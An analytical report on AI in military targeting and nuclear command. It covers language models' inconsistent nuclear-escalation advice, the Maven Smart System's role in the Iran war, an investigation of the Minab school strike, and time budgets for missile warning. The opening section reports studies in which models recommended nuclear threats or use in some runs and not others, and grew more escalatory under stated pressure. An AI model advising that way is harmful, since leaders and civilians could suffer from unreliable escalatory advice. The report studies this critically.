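Armed forces are more likely to ask a model for options than to put it in command, so the consistency of its advice matters. An officer who asks only once will not know that the next answer might be different. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

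Asking the model the same question five times would take little extra time and would expose this kind of disagreement, but not a bias that affects every answer. League and Dawson describe a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, so repeated runs would not have revealed the bias through disagreement.

The way a staff words its question could also change the advice. In Jensen's scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when the country was North Korea and in 10% when it was the United States. Real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap. But a staff that used such a model to anticipate a rival's next move could judge the rival more dangerous than the evidence justified.

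Deadlines are a particular concern because officers short of time would naturally say so in their request. If GPT-5.2 gave advice the way it played Payne's games, its recommendations would become more dangerous when people had the least time to check them. Jensen and colleagues did not test deadlines. In their closest test, they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by 4.2 percentage points, a far smaller change than in Payne's games.

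It is unclear whether such advice would change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. In the aircraft experiments described earlier, however, wrong advice from an AI misled some people. Neither task is much like a cabinet meeting, so the rate at which a model recommends nuclear threats cannot be used to estimate how often a leader would make them.

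## How far AI has sped up military targeting in the field

Armed forces have used AI to find and choose targets in several wars, so there is some evidence from the field. The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

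### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System first gathers data. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models then search live drone video and satellite images for objects such as vehicles, and a yellow box appears around each possible target. A person checks the label. If the user selects the target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same screen, and watches the result through drones or satellites.

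A planned campaign has more stages than the sequence shown in Pentagon demonstrations. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists six. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to units. Maven mostly speeds up building the database, matching weapons to targets and assessing damage after a strike, but the lawyer and the commander still have to read what they receive.

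Much of the time saved seems to come from faster data collection. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. That split is his impression rather than a measurement, but if it were exactly right, eliminating the gathering would make the job about 33 times faster without cutting the time spent on analysis. Any further gain would require spending less time on analysis.

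### What language models add

Palantir connected Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks in late 2024. Users can now ask Maven questions in plain language, and a model can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for lists of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

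Accounts differ on how much Claude did in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps other models work together and does not itself recommend targets. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "generate", which could mean finding a missile battery nobody knew about or sorting a list that analysts drew up years ago. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a senior official credited Grok, another company's model, with a role in the first 96 hours.

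The Pentagon released usage figures but declined to give examples of what the AI produced during the war, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, and language-model use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a day. Heavy use suggests that staffs found the tools helpful, but it does not show that anyone made decisions faster.

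### Where the speed figures come from

The closest figure to a controlled comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a roughly hundredfold reduction in staff for the same output, but it does not show that targeting became a hundred times faster, and it compares an exercise with a war.

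The best-known claims about speed are that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. Both come from an anonymous official quoted in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. CSIS separately describes the first day of the war in Iran, with more than 1,000 targets, as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a day from Manson's book. Together, these figures imply a rise from about 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000, which matches the official's two claims. They may therefore all reflect one estimate and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. The 5,000 is probably the number of targets the software could process, since US forces struck far fewer on the first day of the war.

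The tenfold increase also depends on the baseline. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two comparisons probably use different measures. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, warns in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that armed forces variously report targets, strikes or munitions, and that nobody can reliably convert one into another.

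Better weapons explain some of the increase in targets struck. Airwars reports that the United States opened the 1991 Gulf War with strikes on 150 targets. It flew roughly 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day, according to Economist figures relayed by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. If both figures cover the same attacks, that is nearly nine sorties per target. With guided bombs, one aircraft can now hit several targets per flight, so the number of targets would have risen even without AI. Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. That may be right, but it is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement.

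### What set the pace in Iran

Officials released running totals of the targets US forces had struck. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day figure at a briefing on 2 March, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Airwars records the four-day total, and the Washington Free Beacon's *'Beautiful Symphony of American Spirit'* reports Caine's count for the first ten days. Klare gives the last figure, a White House count.

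| Period | Total by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Days 2–4 | Over 2,000 | About 330 |
| Days 5–10 | Over 5,000 | About 500 |
| Days 11–38 | Over 13,000 | About 290 |

The averages are rough because every total is a minimum. Still, the pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day, even though the software was presumably just as fast.

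CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives several reasons why the pace of strikes varied. On the first day, US forces worked through Central Command's long-standing target list. After that, they probably held back long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. The pace picked up between days 7 and 10, once Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to fly close and drop bombs costing less than $100,000. Then aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS also thinks the original list was running out, and staff needed time to identify and confirm new targets and plan the attacks. FPRI (2026), a US foreign policy institute, likewise cautions that the rate of munitions use in the first four days was not the war's steady pace.

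The Israeli military's announced target counts also fell after the first day of its 2024 campaign in Lebanon, from 1,600 in the first 24 hours to 280 on a day later that week, according to Airwars. A first-day total seems to reflect the length of the prepared target list and the number of available weapons at least as much as the speed of the targeting software.

### How long a reviewer might have had

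No official has said how many people checked targets in Iran. The table therefore assumes 20 reviewers (the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell), each working 12 hours a day, with one person checking each target.

| Targets | When the staff check them | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | On the day of the strikes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | Over the previous 30 days | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 340 a day, the 38-day average | On the day of the strikes | 42 minutes |
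| 5,000 | On the day of the strikes | 3 minutes |

With 200 reviewers, the time available to check each target would be ten times longer, and requiring two people to check each target would halve it. But the timing of the checks matters even more than the pace of the strikes. A staff that started a month early could have spent most of a working day on each target.

Early checks go out of date, however. A seven-hour check in January cannot show that a building changed hands in February. A staff that relies on old checks needs to check again just before the strike, and on a day with 1,000 targets, each second check may get only 14 minutes. Preliminary findings on the strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day point to outdated information.

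### Whether leaders had less time

The decision to go to war was slow. Caine said at the briefing that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, and that forces had been moving into the region for 30 days. President Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, and the operation began nine hours and 37 minutes later, at 1:15 a.m. The United States chose when to attack, so its leaders did not have to decide within the short warning time of an incoming strike, and AI would have had little opportunity to shorten their deliberation even if it could.

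For the steps below the president, RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, lists tasks that AI tools support, including estimating civilian harm as well as the tracking and matching described above. It describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear, and raises the question of whether people still took as long to deliberate while everything around them sped up. Nobody outside the Pentagon can answer that without records of how long officers spent on each decision.

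The side under attack had much less time. US cyber and space forces moved first to disrupt Iran's ability to see and communicate, and Iran's commanders then had to interpret events with fewer working sensors. That left them less time to spare, whether or not AI was used. Iran's account of those hours would be better evidence of whether the crisis timeline shortened than any American strike count.

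The tools may also have been better at speeding up strikes during the war than at supporting longer-term planning. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession, but the Pentagon found that it needed a better way to plan over a 90-day period.

### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the introduction of Maven. Shabibi analysed Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, where the technology arrived in December 2017. The news site Bot Mutiny gives the counts in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

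| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in deaths per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means 9 of 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 32 of 153, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed.

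The increase in strikes could reflect Maven working as its designers intended, but it could also reflect a change in the rules. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, which shortens a crisis timeline without any software. The "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. The Pentagon could help by disclosing which strikes used AI, but it rarely does.

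Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, holds up, but the data do not show that Maven increased harm either. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the early models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

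During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, faster detection gave the commander another decision to make in the middle of a raid, rather than more time to think about a known threat.

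Even the military may not know what part AI played in a strike. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. The Pentagon later admitted the strikes had killed one civilian. But when asked about AI's role, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

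### Israel, Ukraine and South Asia

The strongest evidence that AI can raise the pace of bombing for weeks, not just for a day, comes from Gaza. Israel announced 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of its 2023 campaign, or about 478 a day. Airwars notes that air forces had rarely declared more than 250 in a day before then. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the air force used to run out of targets of military value at a pace of 100 to 200 a day, and that the Gospel AI system removed this limit.

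The daily totals are official, but the explanation for them comes from journalists. A looser definition of a military target would also lengthen the list, with or without AI. The journalists also reported that operators reviewed the proposals very quickly, which suggests that Israel used much of the time saved to strike more targets.

Evidence from Ukraine is harder to use. RUSI says the Ukrainian and Russian armed forces use AI in targeting, but gives no timings. Drones that can finish an attack without a radio link affect the last moments of a strike, not the time available to choose the target. Measuring AI's effect on the whole kill chain would require comparing the time from first sighting to impact in similar units with and without AI targeting software.

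There is even less evidence on the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the only one of these cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, argues in Foreign Policy In Focus that quick detection by surveillance systems sped up alerts in at least one phase of the crisis, and that leaders had less time to deliberate. Afzal does not give a date, a unit or a number of minutes for that phase, and says that political oversight remained intact. Such an effect is plausible and would matter a great deal if it happened, but the essay is commentary and cannot establish that AI shortened any decision in that crisis.

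### Tools that promise options within seconds

Newer tools use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Tucker (2026) describes one that aims to give US commanders new target options "within seconds", along with concerns about how these agents are governed.

The available measurement of agents in military planning shows a much smaller gain than tenfold. Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme, uses agents to help planners at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Teams with the agents completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). An unnamed defence research organization ran the test, but the figure became public through a sponsored e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, from Scale AI, which sells such agents. If the test is sound,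 a ten-hour job takes about 6.4 or 7.4 hours, depending on whether 36% refers to time or speed. The gain may be smaller because mission analysis involves more human judgement than finding a vehicle in a video.

Public evidence on the newest systems may take a while to appear. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and said nothing about their status. They also criticize a requirement to deploy new models within 30 days of release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early results of military AI have not lived up to the hype.

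In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Once software produces options in seconds, as with the plans in the DASH trials, human checks take up nearly all of the remaining time, so a commander who wants to go faster has almost nothing else to cut.

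## The Minab school strike: what investigations say about checking at speed

On the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A wrong target had passed every human check while AI was helping staff process targets unusually fast. Investigators and journalists broadly agree that the military's information was out of date, but they disagree about why nobody noticed.

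The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the morning, based on video, satellite images and interviews gathered by the Associated Press (AP). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February. Staff at the school telephoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The strike came at about 10:45, according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran in March. The school had about an hour's warning, which was not enough time to empty it by telephone, and five parents were among the dead.

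The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. But within a week, the first two stages of the military's own damage review indicated that US forces had hit the school (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN, July 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

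| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, that evening | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Iranian state media | About 150 the next day, later 168 |
| Washington Post, March | At least 175 |
| Airwars | 157–168 |
| O'Connor, November | 156, including 120 children |

Airwars has the best-supported count because it identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. According to Cohen, state media counted 168 children plus 14 adults, but that exceeds Airwars' upper limit, and AP gives 168 as state media's total.

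### How the school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. It became a school more than a decade ago, separated from the base by a wall but still inside the same compound. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that this tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

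That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Officers are supposed to check old entries against newer imagery, according to The New York Times (2026). The imagery for Minab was reportedly seven years old.

Old images cannot be the whole explanation, though. Air Force Times dates the wall between the school and the base to 2013–2016, so images from 2019 should already have shown it. The military also needed someone to notice what the images showed and record it in the right database.

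Commanders had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as repeated warnings to verify the information again. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources told Cohen the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

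US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

The Pentagon had also cut staff who might have caught the mistake another way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at Congress's direction in 2022. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, said this ended its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. But he also said the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he was there, so the cuts did not create the problem. It is unknown whether the office would have gotten to Minab in its updates by February 2026.

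### Who blames what

The published accounts rely mostly on anonymous officials, and they give AI quite different roles.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who said that the compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed both the changes in the imagery and public information about the school. A New York Times report from the same month, cited by Klare, quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". But Klare also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

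In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan (2026), writing in a partisan newsletter, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes well beyond this, since the officials also gave three other causes and faulted people's reliance on AI.

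| Account | Why the error got through | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed changes and public information | Not to blame; might have caught the error |
| Central Command's preliminary assessment, in Klare | Outdated maps, too little supervision | Generated the target list |
| Cohen, July | Commanders bypassed warnings | None described |
| Bloomberg, September, in Erfan | Old intelligence and imagery, staffing cuts | People relied on it too much |

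Much of what these accounts say could be true at once. If software ranked an old list on which the school appeared as a naval facility, the school would be on an "AI-generated" list even though the software had made no mistake. Analysts could have missed the change years ago, and commanders could also have ignored the warnings this year. The main disagreement is over whether staff skipped checks because they trusted the software. None of the accounts gives enough detail to settle that, such as whether the warnings appeared on the screens of the people approving targets, or whether anyone believed that Maven had already checked the site.

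The Pentagon's report, a version of which the investigating officer submitted to Central Command in April, may contain the answer. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage review, when analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. CNN's other sources said both could have been done at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. If Central Command did restrict the interviews, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

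On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the 3 November elections. By comparison, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

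### Would a slower process have caught the error?

More time alone would probably not have saved the school. The US military had most of a decade to discover the wrong entry, with nobody in a hurry, but several reviews left it unchanged. The captain of the USS Vincennes, by contrast, had about four minutes to discover his crew's mistake. In both cases, somebody had already recorded the right information, but it did not reach the person making the decision.

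If commanders had heeded the warnings, somebody would have had to check the site again, and that could well have saved the school. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, so even a short search would probably have found it. If CNN's sources are right that commanders skipped this check to save time, haste was one of the causes of the strike.

A fresh 30-minute check of each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day would have taken 500 hours, or about two days for the 20 reviewers assumed in the previous section, each working 12 hours a day. At two hours per target, it would have taken a little over eight days. The full list of possible targets was presumably longer, and some sites would have needed new satellite images. Still, the United States chose when to attack, after a 30-day build-up, so it largely created the shortage of time itself.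 It may also have been short of people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill targeting jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

AI could have added to the rush even if it made no mistakes. Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon's growing use of AI had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. A check that takes days then becomes the obvious step to drop. This may have happened before the Minab strike, but no public evidence shows that any commander reasoned this way.

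An error by the AI itself would be something different, such as an image model labelling a playground as a parade ground or a language model inventing a report of troops in the building. None of the accounts describes such an error at Minab, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to one. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether the AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify failures that predate it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

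This distinction matters for the remedy. A more accurate model would not have helped if the model was faithfully repeating a wrong database entry.

### Approval without verification

People approved the strike, and they may have looked at the target shortly beforehand. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally confirm targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare new and old satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to find the site odd and request the comparison, which might have exposed the error.

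A person who reads the same record as the software adds little protection, just as a second program adds little by re-reading the same sensor data. Oliverio reports that critics who testified to Congress in September doubted that people could authenticate targets at the speed of AI. A person can approve a target with one click, but authenticating it means finding out whether the database entry for the building is still correct, which can take hours.

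Just Security reviewed six Senate proposals and found that nearly all require some form of human control, but that they do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs for that control to work. A House bill goes further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Even that might not have prevented the strike on the school, because the outdated target database was itself a non-AI source. The check needed evidence from outside that database, whether a person or a program gathered it.

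### More AI, this time for checking

Central Command has since changed its procedures, partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and must do more to refresh planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

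This is a sensible use of the technology. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags nine of them along with 10% of the valid ones. At half an hour each, analysts could examine the 108 flagged targets in 54 hours, instead of the 500 needed to check every target, and could remove nine of the ten errors. These figures are invented, and real performance could be much worse. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, though spotting a tank is a different task from working out that a naval building has become a school.

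Even in this favourable example, 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms. Commanders who see many false alarms may start to dismiss flags without checking them, and CNN's sources say commanders had already bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from one strike plan but nobody fixes the underlying entry, the school can reappear in the next plan. The new flags will help most if a strike cannot go ahead until somebody has answered them, but none of the published descriptions of the changes mentions such a rule.

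### The comparison nobody has published

A single strike cannot show that AI made mistakes more common. American forces hit civilians by mistake long before Maven, and a database error like this one could have killed the same children in a slower war. But speed can do harm even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day hits a wrong one about every ten days, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day hits one about every day.

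The Minab case shows that a person can approve a target that nobody has verified, even when the correct information is already in the military's files. Investigators would need to study other strikes to learn how much haste contributed. CNN's sources said that commanders approved other strikes despite the same kind of warning. Comparing those strikes with ones for which staff had updated the intelligence would show whether skipping the check led to more errors. Comparing targets that Maven had ranked with targets that it had not might help isolate the effect of AI. Central Command should have most of the records for both comparisons.

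## Official documents, expert workshops and surveys on AI in nuclear command

The evidence on AI in nuclear command comes from official documents and the judgement of experts. Journalists could reconstruct the Minab strike, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack to study, and governments keep their missile warning systems secret. Some of the experts used to work with these systems and may not be free to describe them.

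### A time budget for a missile attack

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 10. In that time, sensors must detect the launch, officers must assess the warning, commanders must confer and brief the leader, and the leader's order must reach the launch crews.

The time budget below is illustrative. It allows three minutes for assessment, which is how long NORAD took to judge the June 1980 alarm false, and six for the conference, slightly longer than the November 1979 conference took. The times for the other steps are rough assumptions.

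| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile fired close to shore |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 10 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Conference | 6 | 6 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for the leader** | 15 | −5 |
| **Left if detection and assessment were instant** | 19 | −1 |

A president would probably have less than fifteen minutes to decide. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former US officials, the host refers to presidents having five minutes to decide. The two figures would be consistent if the fifteen minutes included ten to wake the president and set up a secure call.

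Even perfect warning software would give the leader only four extra minutes in this example. That would nearly double five minutes of decision time, but to gain any time in the submarine case, the staff would also have to shorten the conference, when people compare sources and notice mistakes.

These minutes matter most under launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles before the enemy's have landed. A government plans for this if it fears that an attack would destroy its missiles in their silos or kill the people who could order retaliation. The leader then has to act on sensor data alone, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back.

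In other cases, leaders may have days or weeks, as former Project Maven head Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A government losing a conventional war, for example, might debate for a week whether to use a nuclear weapon. AI might speed up its intelligence reports, but its leaders would not have to decide before an incoming missile hit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a one-day workshop that this Washington research group held for 30 specialists in February 2025. Presenters worried more about AI outputs that nobody can check and that are meant for rapid decisions than about outputs that people can check without time pressure.

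### What is in use in the United States

Published accounts seem to disagree about whether nuclear command uses AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly understood that AI was already used in parts of it, mainly early warning and signal processing. But Shanahan wrote a few months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

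Much of the disagreement probably comes from differing definitions of AI. Some experts include programs that follow fixed rules to recognize a rocket's heat and trajectory. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a study for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2023) traces such techniques back to the Cold War and distinguishes them from today's deep learning, which learns its own patterns from data and is much harder to inspect. The workshop report likewise describes current American use as "classic AI" and says it is unclear whether the United States is considering generative models.

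*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a 2025 statement by US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. The statement describes opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This is evidence of an intention to adopt AI, though a vague one.

In early warning, software already does much of the processing of satellite and radar data, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not. Agahi gives no error rates for it.

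Agahi also suggests that AI could spot faulty sensors. That would be useful, but a program that monitored only sensors would have missed the bad chip of June 1980, which was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages.

In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former strategic-stability official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. He gives no figures for either. The danger also depends on how often officers fail to recognize a false alarm. Suppose the present system produces ten serious false alarms in a decade, and officers fail to recognize 1% of them. If new software halves the number of false alarms, but the remaining ones look more convincing and officers fail to recognize 5%, the expected number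 of unrecognized false alarms rises from 0.1 to 0.25 per decade.

NORAD's Pathfinder system combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to feed separate systems. Mishra and Reiner write that this lets operators assess threats faster, but they do not say by how much.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that combines radar, satellite, video and classified intelligence data on space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably two, and give each alert a confidence score. The request is for missile-defence and space software, so it is not evidence of AI in nuclear warning, but the alerts could still influence nuclear commanders. Shanahan worries that AI in neighbouring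 systems could shape what leaders believe without their knowing that AI was involved.

Long's paper also offers reassurance about AI in targeting that events soon undercut. Machine learning already helps sort the satellite images that US forces use to choose nuclear and conventional targets. Long wrote that this had not produced risky results and might help prevent errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US officials blamed partly on outdated maps and databases. He wrote the paper for a roundtable held on 10 February 2026. Eighteen days later, a US strike hit the school in Minab because of another outdated database entry, even though AI was part of the targeting process.

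**Conferencing and decision.** An American president would consult a binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or Black Book, when deciding whether to launch. Long imagines replacing it in stages, as a thought experiment rather than an announced plan. The same pages could first appear on a tablet, then gain links to databases. Later software might guess what the president wanted to know, and eventually recommend a course of action. Long thinks each stage could be reasonable but would probably add risk.

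Small design choices could matter as much as the choice of model. Jon Wolfsthal, then a director at the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts a green box labeled "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one labeled "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but a leader with five minutes may not have time to look at anything except the box.

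Nuclear planners already use modelling tools, for example to plot bomber routes. Long expects AI to be most useful in adaptive planning, the drafting of nuclear options mid-crisis that are not in existing plans. He also warns that rapid planning could cause problems for decision-makers. The Air Force's DASH trials showed that software can produce far more options than anyone has time to check.

**Communications and maintenance.** AI could find new routes for launch orders if an attack cut the usual ones. In the time budget above, a minute saved in sending the order gives the leader as much extra time as a minute saved in detection, and nobody has to interpret the warning faster. Saving time in communications may therefore be safer than saving it in detection, as long as the software can only carry orders and not create or alter them. Maintenance has even less effect on a crisis. TechRadar's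 *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* describes a plan to combine maintenance data from 60 disconnected systems.

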